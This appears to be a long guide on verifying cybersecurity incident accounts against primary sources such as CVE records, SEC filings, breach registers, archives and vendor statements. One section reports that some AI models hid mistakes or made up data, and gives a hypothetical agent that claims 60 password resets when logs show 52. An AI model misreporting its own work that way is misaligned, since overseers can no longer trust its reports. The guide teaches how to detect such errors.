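Searching by product has also become less reliable. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. A product search can miss these records, but a search for the CVE identifier will find them. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), so the database's coverage could change again. CISA published a plan for better CVE records the following month.

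### CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities

If an account says that criminals are already using a flaw, readers can check the claim in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) reports that the catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025. An entry means that attackers have used the flaw somewhere, but it doesn't show that they used it against Alder. Most flaws are not on the list, either because nobody has exploited them or because CISA has no evidence that anyone has.

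The list also affects how quickly US agencies must patch. In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a directive, BOD 26-04, which sets priorities using four factors: whether the flaw is on the list, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Daily Security Review's *CISA BOD 26-04 Mandates 3-Day Patch Window for Federal Agencies* gives deadlines of three days for critical listed flaws and seven for less critical ones. CISA's announcement is first-hand, but it is a summary of the directive and doesn't include either deadline. Anyone checking them would have to look in the directive itself, to which the announcement refers readers.

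### Securities filings

A company listed on a US stock exchange must report a serious incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The SEC publishes the filings, and anyone can search them for free.

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. Suppose Alder were a listed company that learned of the theft on 3 June and decided on Monday 22 June that it was material. If it filed on Friday 26 June, the last day allowed, an account that misread the deadline and dated the theft to "four days before the filing" would be wrong by at least 19 days.

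Companies often don't know the full damage when they file an 8-K about an incident. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), they must amend the filing within four business days of getting the missing information. The amendments are separate documents, marked 8-K/A, so someone who opens only the first filing will miss them. River Financial, for example, filed a report on 25 June 2026 and later amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to Item 1.05.

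A search for Item 1.05 alone isn't enough, the same guide explains, because a company can voluntarily report an incident under Item 8.01, "Other Events", if it has not determined that the incident is material. Upbound Group did this in 2026. Foreign companies use Form 6-K instead, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) notes. A privately owned company such as Alder would normally file nothing.

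This source may cover fewer incidents in future. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably. The SEC also lists a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* that asks for repeal. River Financial's report shows that the requirement was still in use in summer 2026.

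### Breach registers, European reports and court papers

Many US states require companies to tell the attorney general when a breach affects residents, and some, including Maine, publish the notices. The US health department also publishes notices of health-record breaches that affect 500 people or more, which could cover a chain of clinics like Alder. These registers are good sources for counts and dates, but the breached company supplies the numbers. A company may also file several notices about one incident, as Marquis did in Maine, so a reader should check every entry under the company's name before quoting a total. The "date of discovery" can also mislead, because some companies give the day they finished reviewing the stolen files.

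European law requires more incident reports, but national authorities don't routinely publish them. NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services such as energy and health care, requires the organizations it covers to send a national authority a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Each country puts the directive into effect through its own laws, so the details vary.

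Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had previously disclosed vulnerabilities mostly by choice. Each report goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing it to other countries' teams, according to the European Commission.

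Manufacturers use the platform to report to the authorities, so a reader can't check there whether Corvane has reported a flaw. But the law also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, and those notices are more likely to become public. If an account cites "a report filed under the Cyber Resilience Act", the reader should ask how the writer saw it.

Court papers often contain details that appear nowhere else, but they come late and most are written to argue for one side. Marquis's complaint against SonicWall, for example, is good evidence of what Marquis alleges but not that a court agrees. Exhibits, such as emails or an investigator's report, can be more useful than the complaint they support. A criminal indictment is also an allegation, while a guilty plea or a judgment settles more of what is in dispute. US federal courts provide most filings online for a fee, and volunteers share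 many of them for free.

### Revision histories and web archives

A good revision history dates and describes each change. SonicWall's does this, so a reader can see when the company dropped the 5% figure. Many publishers give only the date of the last update, and some give nothing.

When the history is missing, a web archive can partly replace it. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. To find out whether a document changed after an account used it:

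1. Note the date of the account.
2. Enter the document's address in the archive and open the last copy made before that date.
3. Compare it with the current page, using document-comparison software if the text is long. Look mainly at numbers, dates, parties and instructions.
4. Decide whether the account misread its source or used a version that the publisher has since replaced.

The last line of NIST's notice about the database reads "Released April 15, 2026, Updated April 17, 2026", but the notice doesn't describe the update. NIST labels low-priority flaws "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment" in one paragraph and puts the backlog in a category called "Not Scheduled" in another. MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* uses "Not Scheduled" for both groups. This differs from the current page but may match what NIST first published, if the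 update changed one paragraph and missed the other. An archived copy from 15 or 16 April could settle the question. Without one, a reader shouldn't call MeriTalk's wording an error.

The date on an archived page is the date it was copied, so the page may have been online long before the first copy. Some sites block archives, and others load some of their text in ways that archives don't save. If two copies differ, the change could have happened at any time between them. Anyone who plans to rely on a page should save a copy the day they read it.

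Databases need the same care as web pages. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog has a field for whether ransomware gangs are known to have used a flaw, and CISA can change it from "Unknown" to "Known" without an announcement. *Unmasking CISA's Hidden KEV Ransomware Updates* reports 59 such changes in 2025, 24 of them in May, which the security firm GreyNoise found by comparing daily copies of the catalog. One change came a day after CISA listed the flaw, and another came 1,353 days after. An account written in January 2025 could have correctly said that a flaw had no known ransomware use and been out of date by June.

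0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* has checked three lists of exploited flaws every hour since October 2026. According to the site, CISA keeps old versions of its list in a public code repository, but ENISA and the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL publish no history of theirs. ENISA added CVE-2026-58115 on 5 November and removed it the next day. If a writer had cited ENISA's list for that entry on 5 November, the citation would have been accurate, but a reader checking the list a day later could not have found the entry.

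On 24 November the log's totals were two edits and two removals. Both were double the correct number, since the entries below them show only one edit and one removal, each listed twice.

### Ten articles from one source

Dozens of articles about an incident can all rely on one source, so the number of writers who learned the fact independently matters more than the number of articles. The coverage of NIST's notice shows how to tell whether writers did so.

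According to the notice, CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Four other sources repeat this figure, but all rely on the same count by one agency. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) quotes the sentence and credits NIST. Machine Herald (2026), whose article has the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in its byline, and *NIST Overhauls Vulnerability Database* (2026), an article on another website, also give the figure and credit NIST. Starks repeated it in September.

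One source is enough to establish that NIST changed its policy, because NIST decides its own policy. But NIST could have miscalculated the percentage. A rise of 263% means submissions reached more than three and a half times the 2020 level. If someone had confused "rose by 263%" with "rose to 263%", the true increase would be 163%, and every article that copied the sentence would repeat the mistake. Counting the CVE records for each year would be a much better check than finding a fifth article.

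Machine Herald labels its article "Verified pipeline" and lists three sources, two digital signatures and a hash. A signature can show who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. The three sources would count as one if all three took their facts from NIST.

To find out where a set of articles comes from, a reader can look for whatever they share:

- The same unusual number or quotation suggests a common source, which at least one of the articles will usually name.
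- The same mistake is stronger evidence, because two writers who worked independently would be unlikely to make it.
- Long runs of identical wording suggest that one article copied another or that both copied a press release.

Details that appear in only one article need to be checked separately. *NIST Overhauls Vulnerability Database* quotes Dr. Anna Chen of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that NIST "has made clear" it won't go back to analysing everything. NIST's notice doesn't say this; it describes the change as a way to stabilise the programme while NIST builds automated systems, and leaves the longer term open. Another version of the article, on the same website, instead quotes a Dr. Elena Torres of the Center for Digital Trust, and a third copy appears under a different domain. The notice mentions neither expert. A reader should not repeat either quotation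 without finding it in something the expert or their employer has published.

Official-looking pages can also share a source. SIFMA and ICBA, which represents community banks, both signed one letter about Item 1.05. The letter, Gharia's post about it and a news item about it from ICBA (2026) are on three different websites.

### Weaknesses of first-hand documents

A first-hand account can still be biased. A victim facing lawsuits has reason to describe an attack as sophisticated and its own response as quick, and to leave out a warning it ignored. A supplier may prefer to blame customers who didn't install a patch. ICBA's news item gives companies' usual argument for brevity, that published details can guide attackers. That can be true, but it also gives companies an excuse to omit embarrassing details. Statements that go against the writer's interest, such as SonicWall's admission that the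 theft affected all its cloud-backup customers, deserve more trust.

The people writing early notices may be honest and still not know what happened, because the law or their customers require a notice before the investigation is over. A statement such as "We have no evidence that the intruder copied files" may mean that investigators checked complete logs and found nothing, or that they had no logs to check.

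Parts of the primary record may also be machine-written, like the image description in SonicWall's advisory. A first-hand document is valuable because its author had access to the facts, and a model that fills a gap in an advisory lacks that access. The usual signs of a problem are a detail that appears in the summary but not in the body, or a number that differs between a table and the text. A reader who finds one can ask the publisher which log or investigator's finding supports the statement.

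### An AI agent's report on its own work

AI agents now do some of the work during an incident, such as resetting passwords or isolating servers, and then write a report of what they did. The report may be the only description of why the agent took a step, but it doesn't prove that the step happened. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that some of its models hid mistakes or made up data.

Suppose Ellery, Alder's investigator, has an agent reset the passwords of 60 employees. The agent reports, "All 60 passwords reset and tested." The login system's log, which records every reset automatically, shows 52 resets and eight error messages. The incident account should record that 52 employees have new passwords, and someone needs to reset the other eight.

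If the agent wrote a file called "log", that file is part of the agent's own account and not independent evidence. The reader should use records that the agent couldn't write or edit, such as those of the login system or the network. The reader should check each action in the report against these records, to find work the agent claimed but didn't do, and then look through the records for actions the report leaves out. If no log covers a step, the account should attribute the claim to the agent, as in "the agent reported that it had tested the backups."

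### When documents conflict or nothing is public

Checking what each source counted resolves many apparent conflicts. Cyble reports that ransomware groups had exploited 24 of the flaws added to the KEV in 2025, while GreyNoise gives 59 for the same year. GreyNoise also counts older entries that CISA updated that year. Only 24 of its 59 flaws were added in 2025, so both figures are probably right.

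Other errors come from outdated information, which can appear even in recent articles and on official pages. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that the year's total was already above 100,000. A day later, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still cited a forecast of 96,000 new CVEs for the year. The European Commission's page on the Cyber Resilience Act describes the opening of the reporting platform as a future event. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), reports that it opened on 11 September. The guide is the better source on that point, although its title is also out of date.

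If two sources describe the same thing at the same time and disagree, the reader should prefer the one better placed to know that fact. Corvane knows which versions contain its flaw, and Brightrack knows which of its servers held Alder's files. Neither is a good judge of which company was to blame. When both sides have a stake and there is no outside finding, an account should give both positions and say who holds each, as in "Marquis says the attackers used settings stolen from SonicWall; SonicWall says it has seen no evidence of this."

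Sometimes the only public source is a post by a criminal group claiming to have stolen files from a company. The group has first-hand knowledge, but it profits from exaggeration. An account can report that the group made the claim and that the company has not confirmed it, but it shouldn't state the group's count of stolen files as fact.

An unconfirmed claim can still be a good reason to act if acting causes little disruption. An administrator who reads an unconfirmed report that attackers are exploiting Corvane could block outside access to the program for a day while waiting to hear from the supplier. A clinic should have better evidence before telling 40,000 patients that someone has stolen their records, and if the notice can't wait, the clinic should state in it what it doesn't yet know.

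## Checking parties, numbers, dates and identifiers

Once a reader has the primary record, they can check the account against it claim by claim. Finding the same name, number or identifier in both isn't enough, because the record may connect it with something else.

### Who did what, and who says so

For each sentence in the account, the checker writes down the actor, the act, the object (whom or what the act affected) and the speaker (the person or document making the statement). The checker then writes down the same four things from the matching passage in the record. An example is this sentence about the invented break-in at Alder Dental: "Ellery confirmed that Brightrack lost 40,000 patient files."

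| | Account | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Brightrack | An intruder |
| Act | Lost | May have copied |
| Object | 40,000 patient files | Up to 40,000 of Alder's patient files |
| Speaker | Ellery | Brightrack's engineers, as Ellery reports |

None of the four entries matches, although both names and the number appear in Ellery's report. If the record doesn't name an actor, that entry should be blank.

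Some swaps are common enough to look for directly:

- **Supplier for victim.** "Hackers breached Corvane" is wrong if they used a flaw in Corvane's program to break into Alder. The record should show whose computers they entered.
- **Discoverer for attacker.** "Dana Iyer obtained the stolen files" makes a suspect of the researcher who saw them for sale and warned Alder. This swap can ruin someone's reputation, so it's worth checking even in a hurry.
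- **Host for customer.** "Brightrack has notified its patients" can't be right, because a server company has no patients. With two technology companies, the same mistake would be much harder to see.
- **A tool's author for its user.** In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the maker of Claude described how attackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. "Anthropic hacked thirty organisations" would blame the company that made the tool, and that also discovered and investigated the campaign.

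### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

A series of announcements in November and December 2026 shows how easily accounts can merge separate findings. The announcements described weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, and none of them reported a break-in.

A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break much of the encryption now in use. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum cryptography, meant to resist such machines. Two of its standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

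On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The same day, a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to CIRG, the new attack on the standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

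Meanwhile, on 2 December, three US agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports his remarks. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found these other weaknesses and that the lattice papers were unrelated. The statement doesn't name the algorithms.

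The actor-act-object check puts the announcements in order:

| Actor | Act | Object | Speaker and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal Claude model | Found | A quantum attack on some lattice problems | Anthropic, 30 November |
| CIRG | Reviewed | Anthropic's lattice results | CIRG, 30 November |
| NIST | Assessed | Anthropic's lattice results | NIST, 3 December |
| Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Found | Unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
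| Three US agencies | Warned about | The unpublished weaknesses | The agencies, 2 December |
| NCSC | Confirmed | That the unpublished discovery is valid and separate from the lattice papers | Whitehouse, 3 December |

The object column is the most important one here, because headlines tend to call every one of these objects "encryption". The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports the US warning and then, after the word "Earlier", turns to Anthropic's lattice method. The summary line of Chowdhary's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026) uses "but" to join the lattice findings and the NSA's call for faster migration in one sentence. Neither article states that the NSA was responding to the lattice papers, but a reader could easily infer it, and a model summarizing either article could easily add it.

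An account that merges the two findings, without saying what each applied to, would also make the NCSC seem to reverse its position overnight. On 2 December, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the agency's view of the lattice papers. A day later, the agency confirmed a new threat to encryption.

It can also turn compatible advice into a dispute. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The advice is compatible because the NSA was telling operators to move to systems like the ones Ryan's readers already had.

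Checking the speaker column reveals a different kind of error. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), which its publisher labels "AI-generated, source-verified", says in its headline that CIRG confirms "Zero Impact on Bitcoin". CIRG's statement doesn't mention Bitcoin. It does warn that a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, and those systems include the elliptic-curve signatures that Bitcoin uses. Basis Desk inferred that a lattice attack doesn't affect Bitcoin. That may well be true, but the headline attributes the inference to CIRG, a panel of cryptographers. The article lists a newsletter from the cryptocurrency site Decrypt as its "primary source", although CIRG's own statement was public.

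People make the same mistake. Martin's article of 1 December says the panel found no quantum improvement against unstructured lattices, a less efficient kind that the two standards don't use. But in the statement, CIRG reports that Anthropic said it had found none. A company's report that it found no improvement is weaker evidence than an outside panel's own search. Basis Desk's model-generated text correctly attributes the claim to Anthropic.

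Matishak and Martin similarly blur who does what when they describe Anthropic's research as showing "a powerful model that could potentially attack" lattice cryptography. This wording presents the model as the attacker, but the model found a method that would take a large quantum computer to carry out.

NIST's statement opens by mentioning recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA together, but NIST claims to have assessed only Anthropic's. Writing that NIST examined "the recent discoveries" would credit it with reviewing the weaknesses the NSA reported, which it doesn't claim to have done.

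An account of an AI attack on lattice cryptography should give the finder, the date and the scheme, because in 2026 "the AI attack on lattice cryptography" could mean more than one attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys for a small challenge version of HAWK, a lattice-based scheme that NIST was considering. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by another route. CIRG also mentions attacks on lattices that need no quantum computer and build on a result from OpenAI, and it states that Anthropic's finding is separate from them.

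### Attribution and attackers' names

Anthropic attributes the 2025 espionage campaign to a group it assesses "with high confidence" to be Chinese and state-sponsored. An account that shortens this to "China hacked thirty companies" omits both the source of the attribution and its stated confidence. It also replaces a state-sponsored group with the state itself and counts all thirty targets as victims, although the attackers got into only a small number of them.

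Confidence is also different from likelihood. US intelligence agencies use words such as "likely", which their standard defines as a 55% to 80% chance, to describe how probable something is. They use "high", "moderate" or "low confidence" to describe how good the evidence for a judgement is. An analyst can therefore think a group is likely responsible but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single source. Security firms use the same terms but don't always define them, so copying the source's wording is safer than changing "moderate confidence" to "probably".

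Each security firm names attacker groups based on the activity it sees, so one group can have several names. Mandiant calls one group APT29, CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear, and Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard (Nobelium until 2023). An account that lists Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard as two attackers counts the same group twice.

The opposite mistake is to treat two names as exact synonyms. Security firms see different victims, so the group one firm has named may cover only part of another firm's group. Some names also indicate a country. In Microsoft's system, "Blizzard" means Russia and "Typhoon" means China, so a writer who replaces a neutral label with one of these names adds a claim about which country the group is linked to.

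An account should keep the name its source uses for a group and attribute that name to the organization that uses it. If the account gives a second name, the reader can look up the group in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which lists associated names for many groups, and then open the report that connects the two names.

Numbered labels, such as Anthropic's GTG-1002 for the espionage group, need to be compared digit by digit. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and threat reports, files Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report under 37 such labels, including GTG-14020, GTG-14021 and GTG-14022. When labels are this similar, one wrong digit can produce another actor's label.

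### Numbers

A number needs a unit and a clear statement of what was counted, and a share also needs the total it is a share of. Anthropic corrected a unit the day after it published its post on the espionage campaign. It had first written that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A note dated 14 November 2025 corrects this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

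A reader could have suspected the first figure without knowing anything about the case. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, and "multiple" might mean 3. Suppose the model takes five seconds to deal with one request:

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 2,000 | 3 |
| Requests per hour | 2,000 × 3,600 = 7,200,000 | 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 |
| Requests in progress at once | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

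If the first version were correct, the attackers would have had about 10,000 requests running at once, more than 300 for each of the thirty targets. They would also have made over seven million requests within an hour, more than people would normally call "thousands". Under the corrected version, they would have had about 15 requests running at once and made thousands in an hour.

The calculation takes a minute and shows that the number needs checking at the source, where the reader would find the correction. It doesn't prove that the first version was wrong, because a scanning program can send thousands of simple network requests per second and the kind of request is unclear from the sentence.

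A news summary from the legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) still gives the withdrawn figure for the attack speed, "thousands of requests per second". That matched Anthropic's post at the time, but anyone who copies it now will repeat the error. Anthropic also published a separate full report, and a reader quoting a figure from that report should check it there, because a correction note on the post covers only the post.

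Two other figures in the post are easy to misreport. Anthropic estimates that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign but doesn't say whether this is a share of the steps, the working time or something else. "AI wrote 90% of the code" would be a different claim. Anthropic also estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". If that means per target, thirty targets would mean 120 to 180 decisions, so "humans made only six decisions" could be too low by a factor of thirty.

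Mix-ups are harder to notice when two percentages are equal but have different denominators. Whitehouse told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of *UK internet traffic*. Two days earlier, Martin had reported that ML-KEM protects about 70% of *browser traffic reaching Cloudflare*, which carries web traffic for many sites. An AI could merge these into "70% of the internet" or, worse, "70% of organisations have switched". Traffic is heavily concentrated in a few large services, so a small share of organisations can account for most of it.

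The usual confusion in reports of breaches is between records, accounts and people. If a shop loses three million login records and its typical customer has three accounts, about one million people are affected. "Three million customers" would be wrong, even though the number matches the shop's notice. Companies reporting to a register such as Maine's are asked for the number of people affected, while a criminal advertising stolen data will usually quote whichever count is largest.

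Copying can also change a number. CIRG says that Anthropic's attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. When a program extracts the web page as plain text, the exponent can lose its superscript formatting, which turns a 302-digit number into "21000". Twenty-one thousand operations would make the attack sound easy, the opposite of CIRG's conclusion. Powers, minus signs and decimal commas are worth checking against the original page, especially if a model drafted the account from extracted text.

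### Dates

An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when someone detected it and when someone disclosed it. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and published its post on 13 November. The post doesn't include the date the attacks began. It would therefore be an error to write "In November 2025, hackers used Claude…", which uses the disclosure date, or "The attacks began in mid-September", which uses the detection date.

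Sometimes the discovery date isn't public. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they wouldn't publish exact discovery timelines for the unpublished weaknesses, so a discovery date of "November" in an account is a guess. The companies also noted that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed.

Relative dates go wrong when a writer counts from the wrong day. In his article of 3 December, Martin described the lattice papers as published "two days earlier". He was counting from the NSA's warning on 2 December, which gives the correct date, 30 November. Counting from the article's date would give 1 December. Days of the week are a useful test. Elsewhere in the article, Martin says the papers were published on "Monday", and 30 November was a Monday.

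Time zones can also shift an event's date by a day. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) shows a date of 30 November on its page, but its hidden publication data gives 1:29 a.m. UTC on 1 December. Both are right, since that was 8:29 p.m. on 30 November in Washington. Chowdhary's article has the same discrepancy between 3 and 4 December. A program that builds a timeline may use the hidden date while a person uses the visible one, which would put events in a different order in their two timelines. When hours matter, such as in establishing whether a company warned its customers before or after an attack, the account should give the time and its zone.

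Accounts also need the date on which a statement was true. Ryan wrote on 1 December that NIST had not yet commented on Anthropic's results. That was correct for two days, so a draft that repeated it on 4 December would have been wrong even though it matched its source.

Deadlines belong to particular parties, so the actor-act-object check works for them as well. The accounts of the cryptography disclosures contain at least three:

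- Britain's NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030.
- A US executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.
- Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

"Companies must switch by 2027" would combine the date from the third with an obligation that it doesn't contain.

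### Identifiers

Looking up an identifier takes a minute. The check has to confirm both that the identifier exists and that its entry describes the same thing as the account. In an example from CyberThreat-Eval, a model correctly copied a genuine commit ID but reported it as a file hash.

| Identifier | What to compare with the account | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | Supplier, product and type of flaw | The year in the number needn't be the year of the attack |
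| Affected versions | Both ends of the range, and whether it includes them | 7.10 is newer than 7.9 |
| Severity score | Who gave it, and under which version of the scoring system | A high score doesn't mean that anyone has attacked |
| File hash | The name and type of the file | The right length shows only the right format |
| ATT&CK number | The technique's name and description | The digits after the point name a narrower technique |

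The first thing to check about a CVE identifier is the description in its record. If an account of the Alder break-in gives a number whose record describes a flaw in an email program, either the number or the story is wrong. Popular products have dozens of flaws, so a record for the right product can still be the wrong one. The type of flaw helps to tell them apart. For example, a bug that lets a logged-in user change another user's settings doesn't explain how an outsider copied files without a password.

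Small words such as "before" and "up to" determine which versions a range covers. "Before 7.4" covers every 7.3 release, including later ones such as 7.3.2. Whether "up to 7.3" covers 7.3.2 depends on how the supplier uses the phrase. If an account has reworded the supplier's range, an administrator should go by the original.

Severity scores usually follow CVSS, a public system that rates flaws from 0 to 10. The same flaw can have two correct scores, because CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 calculate them differently and because the supplier and the National Vulnerability Database may judge the flaw differently. If an account gives a score of 9.8 without attribution and another source gives 8.7, both may be correct.

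A hash is written in digits and the letters *a* to *f*. An MD5 hash has 32 characters, a SHA-1 hash has 40 and a SHA-256 hash has 64. If an account gives a 40-character string as a SHA-256 hash, the string is either mislabelled or incomplete. If the length is right, the reader can search for the whole string in the supplier's or investigator's report and in a public malware database such as VirusTotal. Its absence from the database is weak evidence that the hash is wrong, because attackers often build a file for a single victim. If the database shows that the hash belongs to a harmless Windows component, that is a good reason not to block it.

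A reviewer can start checking an ATT&CK number by comparing it with the name beside it. The break-in at Alder through a flaw in Corvane would fit T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". If an account gave T1566 instead, the number would be real but would refer to phishing, and a security team that trusted it might spend a week on email training. Even if the number and name agree, the description still has to fit what the investigators found. MITRE revises the catalogue, so an old report can contain a number that MITRE has since retired.

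The same approach works for other numbered documents. Ryan lists ML-KEM as the US federal standard FIPS 203, ML-DSA as FIPS 204 and a third lattice scheme, FN-DSA, as FIPS 206. Shortening that list to "FIPS 203 to 206 use lattices" would introduce an easily missed error, since FIPS 205 covers a hash-based scheme, which some organisations choose precisely because it doesn't depend on lattices. CIRG names only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current lattice standards, so a writer relying on Ryan's list should check the status of FIPS 206 with NIST before writing "three standards".

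### Preconditions of an attack

Even with the right identifier and the right version, an attack may need something that wasn't there. In a 2026 essay, *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software developer who posts as defnull describes AI-written vulnerability reports that begin by assuming a breach and then present its ordinary consequences as a new flaw. Several of the examples come from reports that the developer received:

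- A web server shares the files in a public folder. *If* that folder contains a link to the system's password file, outsiders can read it. But someone would have to put the link there.
- A program trusts cookies that carry its secret signature. *If* the signing key leaks, an attacker can run code on the server. The leak would then be the real breach.
- An internal function fails on malformed text. The demonstration calls the function directly and so skips the checks that normally protect it.

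According to the essay, this happens mostly when someone asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. The essay is based on one developer's experience and includes no counts, so it doesn't show how common such reports are. The developer accepts exceptions, such as a real bug that makes another common bug much worse.

A small change of wording can hide an invented condition in an incident account. For example, "An attacker who has the signing key could run code on the server" in an advisory may become "The attacker used the signing key to run code on the server" in the account. The advisory supports the method but doesn't show that anyone had the key. Because keys do leak, the claim is also plausible. Verifying it requires a log or an investigator's finding that shows the attacker had the key in this incident.

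The essay's checklist for software maintainers adapts well to this purpose:

1. List everything the attack needs, including a password, a setting, a stolen key or a particular kind of computer.
2. For each item, look in the supplier's documentation to see whether it is normal, optional or contrary to the instructions.
3. Look in the incident's record for evidence that it was present.
4. Take away any condition that amounts to a separate breach, and judge how serious the rest is.

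Anthropic's lattice attack has two conditions that a short summary could easily drop. It needs a large quantum computer, and its advantage appears only as the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, becomes extremely large. Ryan notes that the standardised schemes use fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, which are much too small for that. A summary such as "AI finds faster way to break post-quantum encryption" omits both conditions, and the method is slower than the old ones against the encryption that people use.

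Some of the conditions an attack requires can be checked with arithmetic alone. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on a weakened form of AES-128, a widely used encryption method. The attack covers 7 of the method's 10 rounds of scrambling and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and gets the target to encrypt. That is about 4 × 10³¹ messages. Collecting them at a billion per second would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 90,000 times the age of the universe. A writer could describe the result as a real advance in research, but couldn't use it to explain how someone read a company's files.

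Other conditions depend on the reader's system. Suppose attackers can exploit the flaw in Corvane only if an administrator has turned on web access. It would then be wrong to write "All Corvane customers are at risk", and also wrong to write "Corvane customers are safe by default" if most of them turn on web access to exchange files with outsiders. An administrator can check the setting faster than they can work out which sentence is closer to the truth, and should install the fix either way because a colleague may change the setting later.

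## Checking quotations and references

A footnote is a claim that the cited document exists and supports the sentence before it, and a quotation is a claim that someone used exactly those words. Both make an account look well researched, even if no one has opened the source.

### ENISA's footnotes

In late 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with faulty references. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,875 incidents across the EU, and *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis, 2025) covered attacks on public administration. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found many passages inconclusive and began clicking on the links. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, citing the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong.

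A dead link is weak evidence of AI use, because websites often move or delete pages. The address of a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group was stronger evidence, because it contained the name "APT29" and Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A reporter on the story, who posts as hatr, notes that Microsoft is very particular about these names. Microsoft would be unlikely to create such an address, but a model trained on text that uses both names could easily produce it.

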